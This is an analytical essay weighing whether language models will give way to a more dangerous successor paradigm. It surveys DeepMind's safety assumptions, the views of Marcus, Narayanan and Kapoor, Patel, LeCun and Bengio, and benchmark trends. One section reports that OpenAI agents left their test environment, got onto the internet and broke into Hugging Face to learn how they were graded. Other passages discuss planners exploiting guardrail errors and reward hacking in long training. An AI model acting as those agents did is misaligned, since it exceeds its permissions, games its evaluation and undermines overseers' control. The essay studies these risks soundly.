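His whole forecast could therefore come true, and someone at DeepMind could still say that the current paradigm had continued. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, suspects that one or two big ideas are missing. He could be right, and those ideas might still count as further algorithmic progress. A long stall or a return to hand-written rules would disprove the continuation assumption. But the assumption doesn't exclude the dangerous successor, so evidence for it isn't necessarily evidence that language models will lead to transformative AI.

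The safety plan makes narrower assumptions, which might not hold for a successor. Shah and colleagues focus on what large pretrained models learn through gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's numbers in small steps. They leave aside *goal drift*, in which a system learns so much while in use that it develops new concepts and its goals change. In April 2025, they thought language models' reasoning was far too weak for this, and suggested that it might not become strong enough without significant changes to the networks' design.

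They also assume that general ability won't make large jumps as long as research and computing power grow gradually. Progress could still be very fast if AI speeds up the research, but they rule out a single step from something like a chatbot to a system that could replace all human work. If that happened, they think there would very likely be a major problem they hadn't foreseen.

The brain-like system that Byrnes describes would keep learning after its main training, and it might go from unimpressive to superintelligent in a single training run. It would break both of these assumptions but still fit the broad definition of the current paradigm. People at DeepMind would do better to watch for those two changes than to wait for a system they would call a new paradigm. The paper's recommendation that researchers keep monitoring how well AI systems learn new skills partly addresses this.

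Shah and colleagues acknowledge that if progress stalls, much of their research would be less useful, but it would also be less needed, and they say the plan would fail "relatively gracefully". If another paradigm takes over, many of the plans would no longer be appropriate and they would have to rethink their approach. Their evidence is stronger against a stall than against a new paradigm, though a new paradigm would do the plan much more harm. Their case against a new paradigm rests on money, incentives and the absence of a visible rival.

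DeepMind and Byrnes may also disagree less about the years before 2030 than it seems. In June 2025, Byrnes thought five years was probably too soon for a successor. Both could be right if language models keep improving until 2030 without becoming transformative. The six claims bear much less on the 20 years after that, when Byrnes thinks the successor is most likely to arrive.

### A shift that happened in steps

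In another version of the gradual view, the change of paradigm has already happened inside language models. As developers got less from pretraining alone, they added more reinforcement learning, and then built agents that use tools over many steps. Each change built on the last, so there was no point at which a successor replaced language models. On this reading, the forecast was partly right, because pretraining alone did fall short, but wrong that the replacement would come from outside language models.

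Shah and colleagues put chatbots and reasoning models on the same spectrum and say that one can think of a reasoning model as a somewhat more capable chatbot. Agents bring new risks because they have new ways to act, but their company's general approach to safety stays the same.

A commenter on *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* predicted a process like this in 2023. The commenter expected language models to level off, but only after helping people build something better, called "LLMs++". Those models would also level off after helping to build the next ones. Byrnes could then be right that each version has limits but wrong to expect those limits to stop the series. Another commenter pointed out that deep learning advanced quickly through many small improvements, such as better network designs and better ways of adjusting the numbers inside the networks, and thought brain-inspired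 reinforcement learning might develop in the same way.

*AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, extends the gradual view to superintelligence, with AI systems taking over more and more of the research needed to improve AI. Byrnes rejects this mainly because he doesn't expect language models to reach superintelligence. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he also calls the amount of research such forecasts involve implausible. People who hold the gradual view can reply that the amount of research matters much less if AIs are doing it.

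In *What comes next with reinforcement learning* (2025), Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, expects companies to start new pretraining runs less often and to make the reinforcement learning that follows them longer. A developer can copy the model partway through a long run, give the copy some preference and safety training, and release it while the main run continues. Users would get frequent improvements that feel like *continual learning*, the ability to acquire lasting knowledge and skills after the main training has ended. The model still wouldn't learn from its own work for each user.

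But Lambert doubts that developers can extend the present methods to every kind of task. When he wrote, a model in training typically produced 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per attempt at a mathematics or coding problem before receiving a reward. The harder tasks that people wanted to train on next might take 1 million to 100 million tokens, and hours or days might pass before anyone knew the result. The training algorithm would then have to determine from one result which of those millions of tokens had helped. It might also reinforce ways of raising the score that developers would find hard to notice.

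Lambert mentions one reason for optimism. Researchers had expected that progress in mathematics and code would require rewarding a model for its intermediate steps, but simpler methods worked better. Simple methods might work on longer tasks too. However, models usually need many attempts at similar problems, and it's much harder to run thousands of real scientific experiments in parallel than to check thousands of pieces of code. Lambert is slightly pessimistic overall.

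He also doubts that the agents of 2025 had learned long tasks as a whole. His example is Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI said it had trained the system on tasks involving a web browser and the programming language Python, with the same reinforcement learning methods it had used for o1. Lambert takes this to mean that training made the model more reliable at the individual steps, while prompting and a longer running time joined the steps together. Agents can now do much longer tasks, but that alone doesn't show which explanation is right, because a model could finish a long task either by having learned to pursue the final result or by rarely making a mistake on any one step.

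Lambert thinks true continual learning would take an unexpected scientific breakthrough. A model with this ability would notice its failures and adjust its own parameters to do better next time, as people learn from experience. If he is right, developers can't achieve it just by continuing the kind of work they have done so far. The gradual view could still be right if they then found a way to add the ability to language models. If they had to start again with a different kind of system, Byrnes's view would be much more plausible.

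Byrnes doesn't accept that the shift has already happened. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, he discusses checkable-reward training as a "thin layer" of consequentialism (choosing actions for their results). The interviewer was surprised that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become so capable while remaining friendly and willing to accept correction. A thin layer would help explain this, because most of the model's behaviour would still come from imitating people. But developers could make the layer thicker by training for longer, as Lambert expects them to.

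The gradual view is not necessarily more reassuring about safety. Byrnes points out in *Foom & Doom 1* that someone who expects language models to become dangerous may give the same reasons he gives for fearing their successor. They would disagree about whether future language models will have the dangerous features or only a different kind of system will. If the features develop gradually, researchers will have more chances to study them and correct mistakes. But it might also be harder to agree on when to stop, because each new model would be only a little different from one people already use.

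## The views that expect a long wait or a safer successor

Someone can agree with Byrnes that language models will fall short without sharing his alarm, because the replacement might be decades away or easier to control than today's models. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models, gives reasons to expect slow change, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give quite different ones. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, have each proposed a successor they think would be safer.

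### Marcus on networks and money

Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for more than twenty years that neural networks aren't enough by themselves. He wants to combine them with symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for reasoning. Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language column about a recent interview with him, explains why the two might complement each other. In the 1980s, a computer manufacturer saved tens of millions of dollars a year with expert systems, but someone had to enter every rule, and the programs broke down in unexpected situations. Neural networks learn from examples and adapt to almost any request, but they calculate what is plausible rather than what is true, so they make things up.

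In the November 2026 interview, Marcus says that AI companies have been building such hybrids since late 2023 without admitting it. They surround a language model with ordinary software, known as a harness, which carries out the model's requests and controls what information it receives. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the harness of Claude Code, which has more than 500,000 lines. Researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of this code was infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model outputs a request, the program carries it out, and the model continues.

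That percentage is weaker evidence for Marcus than it seems. It describes the harness's code, which doesn't include the model, so it doesn't measure how much of the work the model does. Infobae also notes that the harness manages permissions, tools and memory without understanding the subject. The model supplies the expertise that programmers used to write into the rules. If the harness does count as the hybrid Marcus wanted, the hybrid already exists and companies are improving it, which would fit the gradual view better than a long wait.

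Marcus's argument about money is a better reason to expect a wait. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) says that the AI bubble seems to be popping. Companies train similar models on similar data, so none of them can keep a lead or charge high prices, while training gets more expensive. He cites a report that one family of Claude models cost $10 billion to develop. He also thinks the models are still too unreliable to give customers a good return. By his figures, shares in the chip designer Nvidia had fallen 29% in six months, and those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, had fallen 54%. He admits that valuations held up much longer than he expected.

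Share prices can fall while the models keep improving. Marcus accepts that the models may be getting better, though perhaps not fast enough to justify the trillions invested. But a shortage of money could cause a stall even if nothing is wrong with the technology. Carlini compares language models to the American space programme. NASA's funding grew about fortyfold in its first seven years, and an observer in the 1960s could reasonably have expected a base on the moon. Within another five years, NASA's share of government spending had halved, and it never recovered. Language models have depended on a similar rise in spending. By Carlini's rough figures, the largest training run cost tens of thousands of dollars in 2019 and tens of millions five years later.

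A crash would also delay any successor that needed huge data centres. It would matter much less for the kind Byrnes expects, which needs little computing power, and might speed up its arrival by making chips cheaper and leaving researchers free to try other ideas. So Marcus's financial argument supports a long wait only if the successor also needs huge data centres. He doesn't claim that the wait must be long, and writes that "some future of AI may be better".

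### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on language models stalling. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They expect it to have profound effects, but they reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species that might become superintelligent.

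In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to their view in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. In it, they warn that readers who warmed to their essay of the same name after finding OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing may not have understood it. They predict that AI's effects will be gradual even if its abilities advance rapidly. They also say that their argument applies to every kind of AI, so it doesn't depend on whether language models stall or a new paradigm emerges.

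Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from invention to social change into four stages. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides on their essay, Narayanan uses programming as an example. Developers create a language model, then build a product with it, such as a code editor. Some people start using the product to make simple apps. Eventually people adapt more deeply, and software might become extremely personalised.

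Each stage takes time, and a better model won't necessarily shorten the later ones. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious. Nearly a year after OpenAI began offering models that reason at length in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. The American Medical Association found that the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

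These figures show that access to a technology doesn't guarantee its use. But AI as Normal Technology also reports that use of the reasoning models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to use them, so that users no longer had to select them from a menu. Other delays, such as those in air traffic control, are harder to remove, so we can't tell from early adoption figures how long the whole process will take.

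Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will far surpass people at most of the tasks that matter. They predict that it won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Computers have a decisive advantage in chess because they can do a huge amount of calculation. But Narayanan and Kapoor think a good forecasting team can already learn nearly everything the available data can tell it.

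Scott Alexander objected that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so we have no reason to think we are near the limit of forecasting accuracy. The reply was that human ability isn't fixed by biology, because it includes our tools, so people who use AI improve as AI does. This is a good reply if everyone has access to similar AI, but it's weaker if one group has a system far better than anyone else's tools, as Byrnes expects, because people using older systems would then be competing against the new one.

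The two have changed their minds most about safety. In their 2025 guide, they argued that the risks of AI, like its benefits, arise when people deploy it rather than when developers create it. They also wrote that controlling an AI without giving it the right goals doesn't "even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthrough. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them.

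In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They still think known methods would have prevented the break-in. But they now say that control "is not a solved problem", and that people will be able to control more capable agents only if they invest enough in it. They are cautiously optimistic that this will work.

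They also think the incidents support what they call the continuity hypothesis. The agents' behaviour became public while they were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm, so people had a chance to respond. That is encouraging if systems improve gradually, but much less so if they improve in the sudden jump that Byrnes expects, because most of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe begin after a product's release. They reject the idea that such a jump is possible, and this is their main disagreement with him. In a footnote to the 2025 guide, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI starts to improve itself.

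### Patel on slow progress now and AGI later

People can doubt today's models without expecting a distant or mild outcome. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who hosts a podcast on AI, describes himself as moderately bearish in the short term and "explosively bullish" in the long term. He expects what he calls actual AGI within a decade or two.

Patel's doubts start with the reinforcement learning environments that companies pay for to teach models skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He thinks this makes little sense if AGI is close, because models that will soon learn on the job as people do don't need to be taught these skills in advance. If models won't soon learn that way, he argues, AGI isn't imminent. He quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares the practice to the expert systems of the 1980s, when companies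 paid experts to turn their knowledge into rules. Now companies pay experts to write questions and worked examples.

Patel agrees that for common tools such as browsers, teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. But he thinks most jobs depend heavily on skills specific to one workplace. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher answered that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel argues that each laboratory prepares slides in its own way, and that nobody will build a training pipeline for every small task in every laboratory, whereas a human worker learns these tasks on the job.

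Patel disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about why AI has had little economic effect outside programming. He calls the slow-adoption explanation "cope", meaning a comforting excuse, and thinks the models aren't good enough. Borrowing an argument from Byrnes, he points out that skilled immigrants fit into an economy quickly. AGI should be even easier to take on than a new employee, because it could read a company's messages and files in minutes, and an employer could copy a system it had already tested without risking a bad hire. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and Patel thinks companies would spend trillions on AI that could do the same work.

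Both explanations may be partly right. Companies hire people quickly, so slow adoption can't fully explain why they don't use AI in the same way. But employers already have managers, contracts and laws designed for human staff, and they would have to work out who was responsible for an AI's mistakes. An immigrant surgeon may also need years to get a licence, so Patel's comparison works best for office work with few legal restrictions.

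He finds it very implausible that models without a child's ability to learn could do the research needed to give AI that ability. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* replied that the models would only have to speed up ordinary research. If human-like learning is 10 to 20 years away at the present pace, and models can do nearly all the programming in a few years, the remaining 5 to 15 years might shrink to 1 to 3. That assumes research would go about five times as fast, which is possible only if programming is what mainly slows it. The commenter also suggested that thousands of copies could collect experience and arrange their own retraining, so that the group learned new jobs faster than a person even if each copy learned more slowly. This wouldn't work for everything. Copies couldn't learn to fight wars this way, for example, because there aren't a thousand different wars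 to learn from.

Patel agrees with Byrnes that a system able to learn like a person would be a huge change. He imagines billions of such minds copying themselves and merging what they learn. But he expects continual learning to arrive in stages and to take another 5 to 10 years of work to reach human level. Rival companies would see an early version and soon imitate it, and the millionth copy of the system would have less to teach the others than the first thousand did. His essay is about ability and economics rather than danger, so it supports the first two claims of the forecast but doesn't address the third.

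### LeCun's objective-driven design

LeCun thinks human-level AI could come within 5 to 10 years, though probably not from language models, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, a summary of one of his talks. He thinks language models lack lasting memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world. LeCun (2024) points out in lecture slides that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours. He wants a successor that is "controllable & safe" by design, rather than through fine-tuning.

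The slides of LeCun (2023) set out how this would work:

1. A perception module estimates the present state of the world, using memory if necessary.
2. An actor module considers a sequence of actions.
3. A *world model*, which is a network that has learned how the world changes, predicts the states that would follow.
4. A cost module scores those states. The *task objective* measures how far they are from the goal, and the *guardrail objectives* are fixed terms that add a cost for anything unsafe.
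5. The actor looks for the sequence with the lowest total cost.

We can write the planning problem as

$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_T}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[C_{\text{task}}(s_t)+C_{\text{guard}}(s_t)\big]$$

where $a_1,\dots,a_T$ are the actions, $s_t$ is the state that the world model predicts after step $t$, and the two $C$ terms are the costs.

Suppose a robot has to fetch some coffee by the route with the fewest penalty points, and each second of waiting adds 1 point. The direct route takes 10 seconds but would knock over a toddler, which carries a guardrail penalty of 1,000. A longer route takes 14 seconds and hurts nobody. The totals are 1,010 and 14, so the robot takes the longer route, without having been trained on examples of robots avoiding toddlers. An owner could also give it a new task by changing the task objective and leaving the guardrails as they were.

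A language model has no separate part like this that forbids anything. Fine-tuning makes bad answers less likely, but an unusual prompt may still produce one. LeCun also said in a lecture at Brown that acting without predicting the results is a very bad way to choose an action and "might be dangerous" (Brown University, 2026). If he is right, the language-model agents that companies already sell are riskier than the successor he proposes would be.

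The guardrails are hard to write. A rule against driving a robot arm at high speed near a person is fairly easy to write, but it covers only one kind of harm. A rule against harming people covers much more, but a programmer has to turn it into a number that the system can calculate from predicted states. LeCun's design makes this harder because those states are abstract representations learned by the network, rather than pictures a person could check. The programmer would need to know which patterns in them mean that someone has been hurt. Making a guardrail permanent stops the system from changing it, but the guardrail could still be wrong.

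Better planning also makes a guardrail's mistakes more serious. If a guardrail wrongly scores one harmful plan in a million as harmless, a weak planner that considers 100 harmful plans has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a mistake. A planner that considers 10 million harmful plans will find about ten. If any of those plans would bring the coffee in less than 14 seconds, the planner will choose it over the safe route. This can happen without any intent to hurt anyone or get around the rule, because the planner only looks for the plan with the best score. DeepSeek's trouble with preference rewards was a mild form of this problem.

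Engineers could correct guardrails as they discover faults, as they do with other machines. This seems a reasonable plan for a household robot, whose early mistakes would probably be small and visible. It would be much riskier for a system that could out-plan the people correcting it. LeCun's design gives developers a clear place to put safety rules, but no one has shown that they can write rules good enough for a very capable planner.

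The successor he considers safe also has a lot in common with the model-based reinforcement learning that Byrnes fears, except that it minimizes a cost instead of maximizing a reward. He and Byrnes disagree mainly about whether people can specify that cost or reward well enough.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio accepts more of Byrnes's worry and proposes building a system that doesn't pursue goals. He and his colleagues call it Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The system would produce possible explanations of what it observes, estimate how likely each one is, and use them to answer questions. Its developers wouldn't train it to take actions or to please anyone.

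If $D$ is the data and $H_i$ are the possible explanations, the probability of an answer $A$ is

$$P(A \mid D)=\sum_i P(H_i \mid D)\,P(A \mid H_i)$$

Suppose someone asks whether a new solvent is poisonous. One theory has a 90% chance of being right and implies a 1% chance that the solvent is poisonous. A rival theory has a 10% chance of being right and implies a 60% chance. The overall probability that the solvent is poisonous is $0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.069$, or about 7%. A system that relied only on the more probable theory would have estimated 1%.

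Scientists could use such a system for research, and it could also help people build smarter AI more safely. It could also serve as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and other software would block the action if the probability was too high. With a limit of 2%, the software would block the release of the solvent even though the most likely theory says it is fine. This partly addresses the problem with LeCun's guardrails, because the system becomes more cautious when its theories disagree. The guardrail fails if none of the theories includes the danger, and a capable agent might search for actions whose dangers the theories miss.

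A system that only answers questions could still influence the world. If it predicts that a bank will collapse, customers may withdraw their money and make the prediction come true. Training that rewarded it for such successes might teach it to make self-fulfilling predictions. Bengio's team suggests keeping the training objective independent of the system's interactions with the real world. They also suggest asking the system only counterfactual questions, such as what would happen to the bank if nobody ever saw the prediction.

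These measures affect what the system learns to do, but they can't stop someone from making it part of an agent. A customer could ask which action is most likely to increase a company's profits, have a program carry out the answer, and then ask again. Claude Code's harness acts on a model's output in much the same way. Pretraining only teaches a network to predict text, but companies built agents from the result because customers wanted them.

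A Scientist AI might be safer than a language model even inside such a loop, since its training wouldn't have rewarded it for achieving goals. But the loop would still choose actions for their results, and a company that wanted better results could train the whole system on its performance, which would remove the feature that was supposed to make the proposal safe. Bengio and his colleagues hope to persuade researchers, developers and policymakers to invest in the safer path, but they would also have to persuade them to leave out the last step, even though a competitor might make a lot of money by including it.

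## Whether language models have a ceiling

LeCun and Bengio want to replace language models, but the world needs a successor only if language models fall short. Byrnes thinks they will but has chosen not to publish his full argument, so others have to judge the claim by what the models have done. As of late 2026, that record is strong evidence against a stall but much weaker evidence about whether language models have a ceiling.

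### After GPT-4.5

The case for a stall looked strongest in early 2025. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that OpenAI used about a million times as much pretraining for GPT-4 as for GPT-1. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, used ten times as much as GPT-4. In *A Bear Case* (2025), Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, judged it only subtly better than GPT-4, and OpenAI later retired it. Ilya Sutskever had already told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off, though he had an interest in saying so because his new company had far less money than its rivals.

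Progress might have stalled there if developers had known no other way to improve the models, but they added much more reinforcement learning and scores kept rising. Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best model's score was about 126 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). The first increase was about 10 points a year. Epoch puts growth since late 2024 at 14 points a year, and OpenAI's own version of the index gives 16.4 since August 2025, as the Russian news site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

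Progress in Anthropic's models may have sped up more. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's index of test scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Readers also can't see most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, because Anthropic removed it.

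The public record alone doesn't clearly show this acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could see a steady pace with one jump, at Claude Mythos. The acceleration is clearer when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who trace much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. The two sides disagree about whether progress has sped up, but neither thinks it has stalled.

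Scores have risen quickly on two tests that researchers designed to be very hard. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best model solved about 5% of them when Epoch launched the set in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch declared the set saturated, meaning that it could no longer be used to distinguish the best models. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games that come without instructions, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, recorded a best score of 0.5% in March 2026, 30% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. Astra reached 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

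In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Around the same time, someone used Claude to produce a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Zvi mentions the claim in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* but hadn't yet looked into it. If the proof is correct, it will matter much more than another test score.

A stall is a slowdown, however, and the speed of progress is hard to measure. Lewis (2026) explains in *General capability* that one more point on an AI test, unlike one more degree Celsius, needn't represent the same amount of change each time. A higher score is decent evidence that a model is better, but not of how much better. The index is therefore stronger evidence against a halt than against a slowdown. Still, going from solving almost none of ARC-AGI-3 to solving most of it in six months would be strange during a slowdown.

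None of this rules out a stall later. The empirical camp expects data or computing power to run out eventually, and investors could lose patience first. METR saw no major obstacle to another 12 months of progress at Anthropic, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and wasn't confident.

### How METR measures long tasks

METR's *time horizon* gives progress a more natural unit. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on a range of tasks and then had AI models attempt the same ones. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve of roughly this form:

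$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose $h$ is 16 hours and $\beta$ is 0.7. The model would complete 50% of 16-hour tasks, but it would still fail 20% of 4-hour tasks and 6% of 1-hour tasks.

Horizons have grown faster than even METR's staff expected. In January 2026 the longest was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and Ajeya Cotra predicted about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, after Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, she withdrew the forecast as much too cautious in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). She didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because the suite had very few very long tasks and METR had only guessed how long many of them would take a human.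 The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

METR added much longer tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* had given the same rate and predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. The slowdown hadn't appeared by November.

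The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's human times were consistently off by as much as people differ from each other, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 40 hours could really be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. METR may also have given its harder tasks to its stronger people. This possible bias, which remains untested, would make those tasks look shorter than they should, and the trend could then be wrong too.

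People also read too much into the chart. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how it circulates widely as a sign that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers, although the original tasks were in software engineering.

### What language models still do badly

The models look much weaker on real work. Using figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their staff's use of AI, and allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools, Naam estimates that the models succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

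Part of that gap comes from how each side measures time. METR's figures reflect people with general skills who are new to a project, and a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. Even after a tenfold correction, the benchmark estimates would still be three or four times too high. Real projects are messier than test tasks, and test designers tend to choose work that a program can grade.

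Naam also argues that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. But OpenAI's agents improved quickly at lower success rates. In March they completed without help 23% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and 13% of those lasting four to eight. By autumn they completed 46% and 35%, so they did better on the longer tasks than the March agents had done on tasks half as long. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they handed over, so some of the improvement may not be real. If the figures are roughly right, the agents are getting better at long tasks but are still too unreliable to do them unsupervised.

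Their reliability also varies a lot by type of work. The same agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

Language models do worst where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI researchers said people had supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor. Exceptions included a pretraining specialist who credited an agent with important suggestions, and another who doubted that people would stay better than models at judging which ideas to pursue.

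In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 carry out two complete research projects, starting from the questions behind two papers that hadn't yet come out. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Because the study covered only two projects and stronger models have appeared since, it is better evidence of what was missing in mid-2026 than of what language models can never do.

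Byrnes's own test, founding a company and growing it to $1 billion a year in revenue, is further from being passed than any of these. Companies take years to grow that large, so a model released today could have the ability without having had time to show it.

### What would count against a ceiling

As with chess engines, language models' scores could keep rising while the models lacked an essential ability. Test designers want tasks that a program can mark quickly, and these tasks also suit training with checkable rewards. Developers and test designers will tend to avoid abilities that take months to observe and an expert to assess, because these are hard to train and test.

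Commenters on *A Bear Case* argued in 2025 about whether language models have a ceiling. One, defending the models, challenged doubters to write a test that models wouldn't pass until someone made a crucial breakthrough. He said models had kept passing the tests people wrote for this purpose. Another commenter replied that hard tests are easy to think of, and suggested having a model play new games against average people, find and complete paid jobs on freelance websites, or take a degree at a remote university. A METR researcher wanted to measure the first two, but said the degree would be much harder to use as a test because it takes people years.

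ARC-AGI-3 later tested something close to the first suggestion, and it distinguished people from models for only about six months. This is better evidence against a ceiling than most high scores, because a doubter had proposed this kind of task beforehand as one that exposed the models' weaknesses. It isn't decisive, because the games are short, a program scores them, and developers can train on similar ones.

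Another doubter, replying to Ruthenis, distinguished long tasks by how much accumulated understanding they require. Suppose Alice is halfway through a project when her employer replaces her with Bob, a capable newcomer. If Bob can carry on after a short conversation and a look at her notes, the project never requires much. This doubter expected language models to manage such projects but to struggle, "now and forever", with work that depends on many connected details about one situation that appear nowhere on the internet. A person absorbs such details over weeks, which is one reason many doubters name continual learning as the missing ability.

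On this view, a time horizon of a week is unsurprising, provided Bob could take over the tasks. But it would be surprising if an AI spent six months in an unfamiliar company and came to understand its peculiar software, customers and staff better than any newcomer could, without its developers retraining it for that company. Someone could run this experiment long before an AI earned $1 billion.

If language models have a ceiling, their performance on some essential kind of task should stay flat as their general scores rise. OpenAI's figures for unaided work rose, so reliability on tasks of a few hours is unlikely to be a permanent limit. The ability to design evaluations is a more likely one, but METR's finding on it is a single measurement. If the next three generations of models also fail to design one useful evaluation while their mathematics and programming keep improving, the case for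 a ceiling will be much stronger.

### Ord's calculation

Ord gives a reason why the newer training might be limited, which few others in the debate do. He compares how much information a model receives in pretraining and in reinforcement learning for the same amount of computing.

Each token comes from a list of about 50,000 to 100,000. Identifying one of them takes about 16 bits, since $\log_2 65{,}536 = 16$, so a model can learn at most about 16 bits from each token of text. The next token is usually fairly predictable, so for most of pretraining the figure is nearer 3 bits. As a check, Ord estimates that GPT-4 had $10^{12}$ adjustable numbers, which could store about $3 \times 10^{13}$ bits, and was trained on about $10^{13}$ tokens. That is also about 3 bits per token.

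In checkable-reward training, the model writes a whole attempt and then learns only whether it succeeded. If it succeeds with probability $p$, the result carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit when $p$ is 0.5, the highest it can be. At 99% success it is only 0.08 bits, because the result is nearly always the one everybody expected. So the information per attempt shrinks just as developers are trying to make a model dependable.

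The attempts are also long. DeepSeek's R1 used about 12,000 tokens for a problem from the AIME mathematics competition, and a later version used 23,000. One bit per 10,000 tokens is 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord guesses at a million tokens of output per attempt, or a millionth of a bit per token. At that rate, a model would have to write 3 trillion tokens to get as much information as it does from reading one million tokens in pretraining. Overall, he estimates that models get between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per token than in pretraining, and the gap widens as tasks get longer.

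Ord cautions that these are upper limits, and a model may learn less in either case. Giving marks for partial success would supply more than one bit per attempt. Some bits are also far more useful than others. Learning whether a proof works helps a model more than learning the exact wording of a hasty website comment, which is mostly useless.

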